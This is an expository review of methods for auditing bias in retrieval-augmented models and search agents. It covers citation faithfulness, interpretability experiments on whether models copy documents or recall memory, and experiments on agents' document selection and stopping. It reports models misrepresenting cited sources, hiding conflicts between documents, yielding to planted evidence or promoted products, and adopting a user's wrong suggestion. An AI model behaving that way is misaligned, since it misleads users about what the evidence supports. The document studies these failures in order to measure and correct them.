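An audit of which sources users see needs only working links and accurate labels. An audit of how sources are selected also needs the uncited pages, which citations leave out. In RESONEO's count for ChatGPT, these were more than 90 percent of the retrieved addresses.

In an audit of what the model used, roughly 31 to 42 percent of citations would be in doubt. This includes the 30.6 percent that misrepresent their source. Some of the other 69.4 percent are correct but unfaithful, and if the rates from Abbas and colleagues (1.2 to 15.7 percent) applied to them, they would add another 1 to 11 percent of all citations. The estimate combines commercial products with small open models and different kinds of questions, so it only indicates scale. The total would be much lower for Claude Haiku than for the worst model.

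Dropping unsupported citations changes the measured lean only if they are more common on one side. Imagine an audit of 100 citations, where 65 cite sources that score +1 and 35 cite sources that score −1, for a mean of +0.3. The auditor finds that 31 are unsupported and drops them. If both sides fail at the same rate, the mean stays at about +0.3. If all 31 cite sources on the +1 side, it falls to about 0, and if they all cite the other side, it rises to +0.88. An auditor without access to the model can still check whether the cited pages support the answers, report the failure rate for each side, and recompute the lean without the unsupported citations.

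## Look inside the model for reliance on documents or memory

An investigator who has a model's weights can examine its computation while it writes, not just its answers and citations. Researchers have mostly used this access to determine whether a model took a fact from a document or from its parametric memory, and they can often change which of the two a small model follows. Explaining a skewed answer is harder because the answer involves many sentences and several documents.

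### Layers, heads and the running state

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. It is a running state that each layer of the model updates. A layer contains **attention heads**, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a **feed-forward block**, which processes each token's state separately. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, write the update as

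**x**<sup>ℓ</sup> = **x**<sup>ℓ−1</sup> + **a**<sup>ℓ</sup> + **m**<sup>ℓ</sup>

where **x**<sup>ℓ</sup> is a token's state after layer ℓ, **a**<sup>ℓ</sup> is what the attention heads add and **m**<sup>ℓ</sup> is what the feed-forward block adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into probabilities for the next token.

The model's internal state is a sum of contributions from its parts, so researchers can remove or replace one contribution and leave the others alone. Only attention heads can carry information from a document to the position where the model produces its answer, so researchers look for copying in those heads. They look for memory mainly in the feed-forward blocks, which earlier research linked to stored facts.

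### Activation patching

Suppose a document says that the capital of France is Rome, while the model's memory says Paris. Activation patching tests where the model settles this conflict by copying an internal state from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the document and the question, and record the probability of each answer. Say "Rome" gets 80 percent and "Paris" 10 percent.
2. Ask the same question with a document that doesn't name the capital, and save the internal states. If the model answers "Paris", the answer came from memory.
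3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the state at one layer and one token with the saved one. The later layers then compute from the replacement.
4. Check which answer wins.

If "Paris" rises to 70 percent, the replaced state carried information that affects the choice. If nothing changes, that information may be elsewhere, or later layers may have restored it.

Just before the last layer, the final token's state already contains the answer, so replacing the whole state would switch "Rome" to "Paris" without showing where the answer came from. Researchers therefore patch smaller pieces, such as the output of one head. They also test random changes of the same size for comparison, because any large disturbance could alter the answer.

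Ablation and steering are related but simpler interventions. In ablation, the researcher sets a component's output to zero or to its average. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state to push the model towards one behaviour.

Reading a model's internal state without changing it gives weaker evidence, because a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal states) may detect information that the model doesn't use. *From Parameters to Answers* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using questions such as which continent Kenya is in. The country could be read from early layers, but changing that information affected the fact the model recalled only in later layers.

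### Components that copy and components that recall

Jin and colleagues looked among GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads for those behind the Paris and Rome conflict. In the later layers they found **context heads**, which copy the answer from the document, and **memory heads**, which recall it from training. The model could recall "Paris" from the word "France" in the document and copy "Rome" from the same sentence.

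In the next experiment, eight models answered questions about capital cities, with one false sentence as the context. With only the heads that favoured the document switched off, the average share of answers from memory rose from 49.7 to 93.7 percent. With only the heads that favoured memory switched off, the share of answers from the document rose from 50.3 to 88.8 percent.

Only a few attention heads seem to do most of the copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) reports that about 3 to 6 percent of heads copied at least a tenth of the tokens the model had to retrieve.

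Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied full responses instead of single words. They wanted to know why Llama 2 7B contradicts or goes beyond documents that are accurate, and measured two things for each token it wrote:

- The **external context score** takes the tenth of the document's tokens that a head attends to most, and measures how similar their final states are to the state of the new token.
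- The **parametric knowledge score** measures how much a feed-forward block changes the model's prediction of the next word.

Each score is an average over the response. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the context score was higher for truthful responses than for those with unsupported claims. The knowledge score in later layers was higher for responses with unsupported claims. Adding noise to the copying heads, or amplifying the later feed-forward blocks, made truthful responses less probable than the same changes to other components did. More often than not, the heads had attended to the right text and the model lost the information afterwards.

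The knowledge score is an indirect measure of memory, since a feed-forward block can change a prediction for other reasons, such as grammar.

*Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) traces how a retrieved passage affects Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It describes four overlapping stages. Early layers relate the answer in the passage to the text around it. The next layers pass that information to the question, and later ones pass it to the position where the model generates its answer. In the last layers, the passage's answer competes with the one from memory. Blocking the second stage had a larger effect when the passage was more relevant, so Wang and colleagues think the model assesses relevance at that stage.

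They also looked for individual neurons, the units inside feed-forward blocks, that were active mainly with a passage or mainly without one. Then they switched off each group. These are the shares of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B, averaged over three sets of questions:

| Passage | No change | Memory neurons off | Document neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 56.0% | 49.4% | 43.3% |
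| Noisy | 16.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Switching off the document neurons lowers accuracy more when the passage is good and raises it slightly when the passage is noisy, which is consistent with their label. The results for the memory neurons fit their label less well. If these neurons only recalled facts, switching them off should have done little harm when the passage contained the answer, but accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The table doesn't show the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so some of each drop may come from general damage to the model.

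### Steering with an arbitration vector

Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, built a single vector to switch a model between copying and recall. They collected 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact, such as the continent a place is on or where a person died. Each example contains a false answer in either a relevant or an irrelevant sentence. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence says the ridge is in the Americas. The irrelevant sentence mentions the Americas in connection with heirloom seeds and doesn't mention the ridge.

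The **arbitration vector** is the difference between the model's average states for the two kinds of sentence:

**v** = mean state (irrelevant) − mean state (relevant)

To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to the state at a chosen layer and token:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

A positive α makes the state look more like one from an irrelevant sentence, so the model should ignore the document and recall the answer. A negative α should make it copy. They tested recall with documents that stated a false answer with authority, and copying with vague documents that the model normally ignored. These are the highest success rates at any layer on one set of questions, PopQA:

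| Model | Recall restored (α = +30) | Copying induced (α = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma 2B | 74% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 25% | 15% |

Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall, although the success rates are higher for recall. Copying took an intervention one-tenth as large, worked whether they applied it to the subject, the false answer or the last token, and barely affected fluency. Restoring recall worked only at the false answer, since the last token was too late, and it made the text much less fluent.

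The prompt may explain part of this asymmetry. It included an instruction to copy the answer from the context if it was there and otherwise to use the model's own knowledge, so steering towards copying was consistent with the instruction, while steering towards recall opposed it. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have shaped the boundary they measured.

The vector may also have limited use for disputed questions. It separates relevant sentences from irrelevant ones, but all the papers in a minimum wage context are relevant, so it wouldn't show why the generator relied on Neumark and Shirley and not on Dube.

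### Whether heads have fixed roles

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, argue that the most influential attention heads both copy from documents and recall from memory, and that a head's role depends on the input. Comparing a group of copying heads with a group of recalling heads may therefore not show how much the model relies on each source.

When the document was one terse sentence, removing any one of the top four attention heads from Gemma 2B raised the probability of the document's false answer by 0.11 to 0.18. When the document was a coherent passage with supporting details, removing two of the same heads, one at a time, lowered that probability by 0.13 and 0.17.

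The effects of intervening on several heads also aren't additive. With coherent passages, the unmodified model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Intervening on the best head raised this to 0.12, and intervening on the top three raised it to 0.24, but intervening on the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing early heads alters the input to later heads, and therefore what those heads do. Their steering method saves the heads' outputs from an unmodified run and adds scaled copies in a second run.

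*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and found more stability. On terse conflicts, eight or nine of the ten most important heads stayed the same, and only two or three heads per model family switched between context and memory roles. Removing five context heads lowered the untuned models' rate of following the document by 31 to 83 percentage points. Removing five random heads from the same layers changed that rate by an average of at most 3 points.

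These results are compatible. Pandere and colleagues changed the model's training and kept the prompts the same, while Li and colleagues changed the document and kept the model the same. A head may keep its role through training and still behave differently when the passage is more detailed.

The kind of passage also had a large effect on behaviour in Pandere and colleagues' tests. The table gives the share of prompts where each model followed a false document:

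| Model | One sentence, before tuning | One sentence, after tuning | Passage, before tuning | Passage, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuned models usually rejected a false sentence on its own but accepted the same claim in a longer passage. The passages repeated the false answer three to five times and ended with an explicit question, so repetition or format could explain part of the difference. Because retrieved documents are more like the passages, tests with single sentences probably understate how much a deployed model follows its documents.

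A head's label also depends on the test. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) compares heads that copy text with heads that control attention to relevant context, and only five of the top 20 in each group were the same. The idea of a single balance between documents and memory may also be too simple. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) finds that representing how models combine the two sources takes two dimensions rather than one, which allows for answers that draw heavily on both sources or on neither.

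### Credible sources and conflicting documents

A model may follow a document because it sounds authoritative. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this with false claims worded either authoritatively ("The grass is definitely purple") or as unverified rumours. They also took prompts where the claim was true, averaged the difference between the model's internal states for authoritative and doubtful wording, and treated the result as a direction for authority.

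On the rumour prompts, steering Qwen 2.5 7B along this direction by four times the average difference raised the share of answers that followed the claim from 14 to 76 percent. But steering that strongly may take the model's internal state outside its normal range, so the result doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses this direction.

The researchers therefore also swapped naturally occurring values between matching prompts. If *z*<sub>H</sub> and *z*<sub>L</sub> are the positions of the high- and low-authority states along the direction **s**, the edited low-authority state is

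**h**′<sub>L</sub> = **h**<sub>L</sub> + (*z*<sub>H</sub> − *z*<sub>L</sub>)**s**

This is a narrow form of activation patching, because only the position along **s** changes. They made the swap in both directions at eight layers and report that it closed 68 percent of the gap between the two wordings in Qwen, 56 percent in Llama and 30 percent in OLMo.

The measure adds the effects of the two swaps, so a perfect result would be 200 percent. Suppose a model follows the definite claim 90 percent of the time and the rumour 10 percent. If one swap lowers the first figure to 63 and the other raises the second to 37, each closes about 34 percent of the 80-point gap, and the measure gives 68 percent. Dividing the reported percentages by two shows that the average swap closed 15 to 34 percent of the gap. Random directions closed almost none of it, so the direction contributes to the choice but accounts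 for less than half of the wording's effect.

The direction also transferred poorly between subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colour questions closed 9 percent of the gap, while one learned from materials questions closed 57 percent. In another test, on US states and countries, probes separated high from low authority almost perfectly across the two subjects, but swapping values at any single layer changed the model's choice by less than 4 percentage points.

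A publisher's name can have a similar internal effect. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that in models that read images as well as text, credibility ratings for news brands form in layers 19 to 21. The brand counted about 1.8 times as much as the content. The models judged a respected brand credible even when the article had warning signs, and a less respected one not credible even when the article was well sourced. A model that weights the name this heavily could discount a sound study because of who published it.

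*Hidden Commitment* (Assefa and Cho, 2026) comes closest to the problem of one-sided answers, because its models read two documents that disagree. For example, one document dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and the other to 1985. In the internal state of Qwen 3.5 0.8B, Assefa and Cho found a direction that showed which document the answer would follow, even when they reversed the order of the documents. Pushing the state one way along this direction raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5 to 74.7 percent, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 32.2 percent. Pushing it along a random direction left the share between 51.0 and 52.3 percent.

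Whether the model mentioned the conflict depended on a different direction, in a later layer. Even when the prompt asked the model to describe any conflict, only 35.3 percent of answers did so. Assefa and Cho took 109 answers that did not mention the conflict and regenerated them while steering the model towards disclosure. At best, 46 of the new answers acknowledged the conflict and 56 remained one-sided.

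This separation resembles the one between evidence weighting and final synthesis, with one signal for which document the answer follows and another for whether it acknowledges the disagreement. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports that a simple probe on one layer could detect whether the evidence was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory in all 16 models tested, with up to 91 percent accuracy. Steering results were weaker in Gemma 3 1B, the second model Assefa and Cho tried. Only 28 of 960 answers switched documents, compared with 2 for a random direction.

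### From one fact to a skewed answer

Some of these findings should apply to an investigator's own system. Internal states can contain information about a conflict that the answer leaves out, and changing a few components can change which source a model follows. Heads identified in an untuned model are worth testing in its tuned version. But layer numbers, head labels and steering vectors from one study are only starting points for another model or subject, because the authority direction transferred so badly.

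Reliance on documents is also different from skew, since either the documents or the model's memory can be one-sided. To interpret an internal measure of reliance, an investigator needs to know the lean of the documents and the lean of the model's closed-book answers. If both are +0.8, the investigator can't tell from the answer which source the model used. An internal measure would be most useful in this case, but most researchers have calibrated their measures on prompts where the two sources conflict.

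A model's memory can also affect which document it copies. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL one sentence that agreed with its memory and one that didn't. The model gave the remembered answer 97.6 percent of the time, but it copied that answer from the agreeing sentence instead of recalling it. The agreeing sentence came first in their template, so its position may have helped. If newer models do the same with minimum wage papers, an investigator would see strong copying from a paper on job losses and might blame the documents for the bias, even though the model copied that paper because it agreed with its memory.

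Most of the experiments used models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and answers of a word or two. Short answers such as "Rome" and "Paris" can't both be right, but two papers can both be right if one finds job losses in one industry and the other finds little effect overall. A long answer may also take its figures from documents and its conclusion from memory. If only the last of ten sentences came from memory, an average reliance score would hide this, so the investigator should score each sentence separately. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis* provides a method for this by tracking the use of memory and context step by step while a model writes an explanation.

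The test documents are often artificial too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that documents retrieved for real claims rarely conflict directly with a model's memory, and that artificial datasets exaggerate how often models reject their context. Another study from the same research group traced predictions to their sources through training examples and through neurons, and the two methods gave different explanations. An investigator should therefore check an internal explanation with a second method, such as removing the document the model seems to have used.

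### An experiment to link an internal signal to skew

To show that an internal signal explains a skew, an investigator has to change the signal and measure the lean of complete answers. Suppose they want to know whether a model's memory about minimum wages biases how it combines studies. They could invent four studies of equal quality, two on each side, and then rewrite them to be about a fictional policy on which the model has no opinion, keeping the methods, numbers and order the same.

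The investigator first finds a candidate signal, such as a direction for reliance on memory, using other disputed topics. They then run both versions, record the signal at each sentence, and patch its value from the fictional-policy run into the minimum wage run as the model writes. These are invented results, averaged over many sets of studies and orders:

| Run | Average score of the answer |
|---|---|
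| Minimum wage | +0.40 |
| Fictional policy | +0.05 |
| Minimum wage, signal patched | +0.15 |
| Minimum wage, random direction patched | +0.38 |

The patch lowers the skew by 0.25, and a random patch lowers it by 0.02, so about 0.23 of the original 0.40 depends on the signal. The evidence for this is stronger if the reverse patch, which inserts the minimum wage value into the fictional-policy run, makes that answer lean towards job losses.

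The same patch should also work on an unbalanced set. If three of the four studies find job losses, the evidence averages +0.5, and a fair answer should lean toward job losses. A patch that brings this answer's score to 0 has only made the model vaguer or more hesitant, and on the balanced set that would look like a success.

Numerical answers would avoid the errors of a judge model. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) has models combine conflicting estimates from several sources and measures the pull of one source as

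SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*)

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the estimate from the source of interest and *c* is the average of the others. Suppose one study gives an own-wage elasticity of −0.4, three others average −0.1, and the model answers −0.25. The index is 0.5, twice the 0.25 that equal weighting of the four studies would give. An investigator could test whether patching a signal for source credibility brings it closer to 0.25.

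Political leaning could also explain the skew and needs its own test. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes internal directions that steer generated text towards a political position, and *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies individual neurons linked to political stance. A generator could process all four studies correctly and still slant its conclusion because of such directions or neurons. If patching the political direction reduces the skew but patching the memory direction doesn't, making the model rely more on its documents is unlikely to help.

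## Diagnose agents that search in several rounds

Patching a model's internal state works best when every run reads the same documents. But a search agent chooses its documents as it goes, and what it finds in one round affects what it searches for in the next. An agent that opens Neumark and Shirley's review first may then search for "minimum wage job loss estimates", find more papers that report job losses, and stop before it reaches Dube's paper. Its report would then lean towards job losses.

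*DeepTRACE* reports that research agents from several companies gave one-sided answers to between 54.7 and 94.8 percent of debate questions. The audit covers only finished answers, so it doesn't show which stage introduced the bias.

### How early documents shape later ones

Xiao and colleagues measured this feedback in Open Deep Research, a public research agent. Each pair of runs used the same question, documents, saved starting state and first query, but the supporting documents ranked first in one run and the opposing documents ranked first in the other. By the fourth round, 63.9 percent of the pairs had produced different queries, and 75.0 percent had read a different sequence of documents. The ranking could change a query only through what the agent had read. The researchers reused the model's stored response whenever its input was the same, so random variation can't explain the different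 queries.

The documents an agent reads are therefore not a fair sample of the ones it could have read. How much two runs diverge depends on the question. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent five times on each question and measured how much the runs' queries overlapped, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the overlap fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. On two other benchmarks, it was still above 0.54 in the third round. Early choices also did the most damage on BrowseComp, where Zhou and colleagues traced about 78 percent of failures to the exploration stage, compared with about 6 percent on one of the other benchmarks.

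Agents also settle on conclusions too early. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) planted evidence at the start of Open Deep Research runs that used GPT-4o. When the evidence supported or contradicted the claim under study, the agent adopted the planted position in 56 to 62 percent of runs before finding independent support. They also varied the agent's starting belief. Later evidence overturned 24.0 percent of the conclusions the agent had accepted along the way when it started from the most plausible of five beliefs, compared with 46.4 percent when it started from the least plausible.

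Agents make many mistakes that don't affect the final answer, so the first mistake in a log may not have caused the bias. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts check 2,790 runs and found errors in 36.9 percent of the successful ones. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails? (2026)* defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest step that leads to the wrong outcome, and uses a language model to find it in an annotated record of the run. To test whether a step caused the bias, an investigator can restart the agent just before that step, change it, and compare the final answers over several runs.

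### What to log

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Each query | Whether the agent began searching for one side |
| The results of each search, in order, with titles and snippets | Whether opposing documents reached the agent |
| Each page the agent opened, and the text it received | Whether the agent could have read the opposing evidence |
| The probability of choosing each document | How to correct for uneven selection |
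| The probability of stopping after each round, and the budget | How to correct for searches that end early |
| The final answer | Whether the conclusion matches what the agent read |

Developers can get much of this from commercial systems. OpenAI's documentation for its web search tool distinguishes between searching, opening a page and finding text within a page, and says search records "usually (but not always)" include the queries. OpenAI's *Deep research* guide describes a similar list of the calls behind each answer, and its *Input Items* reference page lists search results and sources as optional fields.

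The probabilities are harder to get. In a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that rules out token probabilities for reasoning models, although the thread also includes a report of getting some from GPT-5.1. Token probabilities wouldn't be enough anyway, because a reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it picks a page, and different reasoning can lead to different pages. The probability of picking a page is an average over everything the model might have written first.

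An investigator who can save the agent's state could restart it 100 times from the same point and count how often it opens each page. This gives rough estimates for pages the agent opens often, but not for pages it rarely opens. If the agent has a 1 percent chance of opening a page on each restart, it would never open that page in 37 percent of such tests, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that it can't.

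Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the agent's search tool with one that assigned every document a probability, recorded it and drew one document at random. The agent still planned the research, wrote the queries and composed the report. In another experiment, the model recommended whether to stop, and a program converted its recommendation into a stopping probability of 0.75 or 0.10. These probabilities are exact, but they describe the researchers' program rather than a model that picks its own pages.

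### Estimating what the whole pool supports

With these records, Xiao and colleagues estimate the average score of the whole candidate pool from the few documents the agent read. They call the method Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS). Its raw estimate is

θ̂ = *m̄* + (1/*K*) Σ (*Y*<sub>*t*</sub> − *m*<sub>*t*</sub>) / (*N* · *p*<sub>*t*</sub> · *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

where the sum runs over the rounds that took place, and

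- *m̄* is the average predicted score of all *N* documents in the pool, from a model that makes its predictions before the search starts
- *Y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the actual score of the document the agent read in round *t*, and *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is its predicted score
- *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability of choosing that document in that round
- *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability of getting as far as round *t* without stopping
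- *K* is the maximum number of rounds.

The estimate starts from the prediction and corrects it using the errors found when the agent reads a document. An error gets more weight if the agent was unlikely to choose that document, because it also stands in for similar documents that the agent usually skips. Errors in late rounds also get more weight if many runs would have stopped sooner.

Suppose the pool has ten papers on the minimum wage, five supporting (+1) and five opposing (−1), and the predicted score is 0 for all of them. The agent reads one paper, with a 16 percent chance of choosing each supporting paper and a 4 percent chance of choosing each opposing one. A supporting paper gives an estimate of 1 / (10 × 0.16) = +0.625, and an opposing paper gives −1 / (10 × 0.04) = −2.5. The agent reads a supporting paper 80 percent of the time, so the estimates average 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5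 = 0, which is the true average of the pool. Without the correction, the average would be 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the raw estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor. The proof assumes that the logged probabilities are correct, that every document has some chance of being selected at every point in the search, and that every round has some chance of taking place.

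An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run. In this example, a run gives either +0.625 or −2.5, and the second is outside the scale. To reduce this variation, CESS moves the estimate part of the way back to the prediction *m̄*. In the test on Open Deep Research, the researchers first limited the raw estimate to the range from −1 to +1 and then moved it halfway. In the example, this gives +0.31 or −0.5, with an average of +0.15. The estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average, but it varies much less between runs, and its average is still closer to 0 than the uncorrected average.

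If the agent can never reach some documents, the method can't recover the pool average and gives an interval instead. Suppose a fifth of the pool is out of reach and the rest averages +0.5. The unreachable documents could all score −1 or all score +1, so the pool average lies between 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.2 and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = +0.6. The interval's width is always twice the unreachable share. In one simulation, Xiao and colleagues made selection deterministic, which left 3.6 percent of documents within reach. The interval always contained the true value, but it covered about 96 percent of the scale from −1 to +1.

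### How well the correction works

The test on Open Deep Research used 36 claims from PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of evidence for and against debatable claims. Two rankings and three repetitions per claim made 216 runs. The table gives the results after two documents. Order sensitivity is how much an estimate changes when the opposing documents rank first instead of the supporting ones.

| Estimate of the pool average | Mean error | Order sensitivity |
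|---|---|---|
| Average of the documents read | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without the final adjustment | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the average of the documents read, CESS cut the error by 60.1 percent and order sensitivity by 87.2 percent. However, the prediction alone achieved about 97 percent of that reduction in error without using anything the agent read. The average is also a weak baseline. Most PERSPECTRUM documents score +1 or −1, so the average of two is usually −1, 0 or +1, however balanced the pool is.

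On questions from MS2, a benchmark built from medical reviews, the agent read four documents, and the prediction alone did worse than their average. CESS still did best, but it cut the error by only 9.2 percent and order sensitivity by 39.4 percent. In a ten-round test on PERSPECTRUM, a simpler method moved the average of the documents read three-quarters of the way towards the typical average on other questions. This method had a lower error than CESS (0.243 against 0.310) but was more sensitive to order.

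The method is useful when scoring documents takes a lot of work, for example when experts have to read each study. An investigator who can score every document in the pool doesn't need an estimate, because they can calculate the average directly.

### Why a corrected estimate can't measure the search

Suppose the papers an agent reads average +0.6 when supporting papers rank first and −0.4 when opposing papers do. The ranking has shifted the average by 1.0. If CESS works, the corrected estimates from both runs will be near 0, the average of the pool. Someone who compared only the corrected estimates would conclude that the ranking made no difference.

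Xiao and colleagues prove that this happens with any such correction. Call the two ways of searching *g* and *g*′, and the pool average θ\*. If the estimate averages θ\* under every way of searching, then

E[θ̃(*g*) − θ̃(*g*′)] = θ\* − θ\* = 0

even when the two searches led the agent to read very different evidence. The correction works by removing the effect of the search, so it leaves nothing from which to measure that effect.

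The investigator can still estimate the skew that selection added by subtracting the corrected estimate from the average of the documents read. But this doesn't show whether the agent's choice of documents or its decision to stop caused the skew. To find that out, the investigator has to change each decision and rerun the search.

### Changing selection and stopping separately

Xiao and colleagues did this on 200 MS2 questions with two models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Each question went through four versions of the search:

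| | Always ten rounds | Agent decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Documents chosen at random | *A* | *B* |
| Documents chosen by the agent | *C* | *D* |

Each letter stands for the average score of the documents read. The effect of selection is *C* − *A*, the effect of stopping is *B* − *A*, and the interaction is *D* − *C* − *B* + *A*. With three repetitions of each version, the experiment took 4,800 runs. When the agent could stop, it stopped after about five rounds on average.

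The researchers then checked whether a question that showed a large effect in one repetition also showed it in the others. A repeatability of 1 means the differences between questions are fully consistent, and 0 means they are noise. Repeatability was about 0.68 for selection with both models, and about 0.10 for stopping.

Those figures are for averages over three repetitions. The standard conversion gives about 0.41 for a single repetition of the selection test and 0.04 for the stopping test. An investigator would need almost 60 repetitions per question to measure the stopping effect as reliably as the selection effect. A claim that early stopping skewed a particular report therefore needs far more evidence than one comparison.

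The design of the stopping test may partly explain this. The test measured the effect of stopping when documents arrived in random order, and five random documents have the same expected average as ten unless the decision to stop depends on their contents. Stopping could matter much more for an agent that reads all the supporting papers first and would have reached the opposing ones in round eight, but that effect would appear in the interaction.

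The experiment's results also agreed with the proof. Differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the selection effects that the researchers measured directly (rank correlations of 0.27 for OLMo and 0.24 for Qwen).

### What makes an agent stop

Agents may stop searching because they have found something acceptable. In *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol shopped in an online store with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. It bought the best product in 90 percent of runs when the store was neutral, but in none of the 50 runs when the store promoted other products. All 50 ended on the first page of results, with a product that met the user's basic requirements. An agent researching the minimum wage could likewise stop after finding three credible papers that agree.

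Agents may also stop because they have run out of budget. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. They asked the agents whether each result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question would not influence the run. The agents called 97 to 100 percent of the irrelevant results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7 percent of questions. When told how many actions they had, the smaller models gave most of their answers on the last one. Doubling the budget moved those answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without making them more accurate.

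To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues compare runs at the same step:

Δ = *P*(answers | every result so far useless) − *P*(answers | latest result useless, an earlier one useful)

Δ is 0 for an agent that stops only because of the number of steps, and positive for one that gives up on a failing tool. All the open models had a negative Δ without intervention, meaning they were more likely to answer if they had found something useful earlier.

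The same comparison could test for bias. An investigator could take runs in which the agent has read four papers and compare how often it stops when all four report job losses with how often it stops when one of them doesn't. Saving one run and swapping a single paper in it would make the runs comparable. Some difference is reasonable because unanimous evidence leaves less to resolve. But an agent that stops when its sources agree will rarely discover that its first page of results was one-sided.

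### Result order and dead ends

Xiao and Yu tested how an agent's starting conditions affect each step of its search. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with a question, a correct answer and 19 to 29 short documents, and ran ten models on them. The names were invented, so the models couldn't answer from memory. A model could run a keyword search, which returned up to three results with short snippets, or open a document in full.

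**Result order.** In the first experiment, the opening page of results had one document supporting the correct answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Only the order of the two supporting documents changed. Putting the one for the wrong answer first made models more likely to give that answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with enough usable responses.

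As a control, Xiao and Yu put all the evidence in the prompt. Its order then had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models, much as Randl and colleagues had found with supplied documents. But the control also gave the models the full text and didn't require them to use one of their three actions on each document, so it differed from the original setup in more than the absence of active search.

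The order of results can affect what an agent opens or what it concludes afterwards. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened a document that supported the correct answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but did so in 43 percent of the others. MiniMax M2.5 opened such a document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of them. Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they moved an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agent looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and rejected it every time. Afterwards, it looked at the product in all 60 runs and bought it in 48.

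The results for Opus 5 are less clear than they look, because the snippets often revealed the answer. A model that didn't open the correct document may still have read its main claim in a snippet, so an investigator should score the snippets as well as the pages.

In the second experiment, the model's context already contained ten fruitless search steps, and the researchers counted how often it switched to a productive line of search. Because a long history could distract a model regardless of its content, they also tested ten neutral search steps of about the same length.

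Qwen3-Next switched in every trial without a history, in 87 percent of trials with the neutral history, and in 23.5 percent with the dead-end history. So 13 points of the drop came from having any history, and 63.5 came from its content. Seven other models were 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely to switch after the dead end than after the neutral history, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. Attributing the same work to someone else made no detectable difference, which suggests that the models weren't defending their own earlier choices.

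### Failing to find, open or use counter-evidence

In the third experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they weren't sure and asked the model to check. Here, counter-evidence means documents that support the correct answer. Each cell gives the rate without the suggestion, followed by the rate with it:

| Model | Counter-evidence in results | Counter-evidence opened | Wrong answer after opening it | Loss of accuracy |
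|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% | 43.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% | 42.0 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% | 34.0 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% | 21.5 points |

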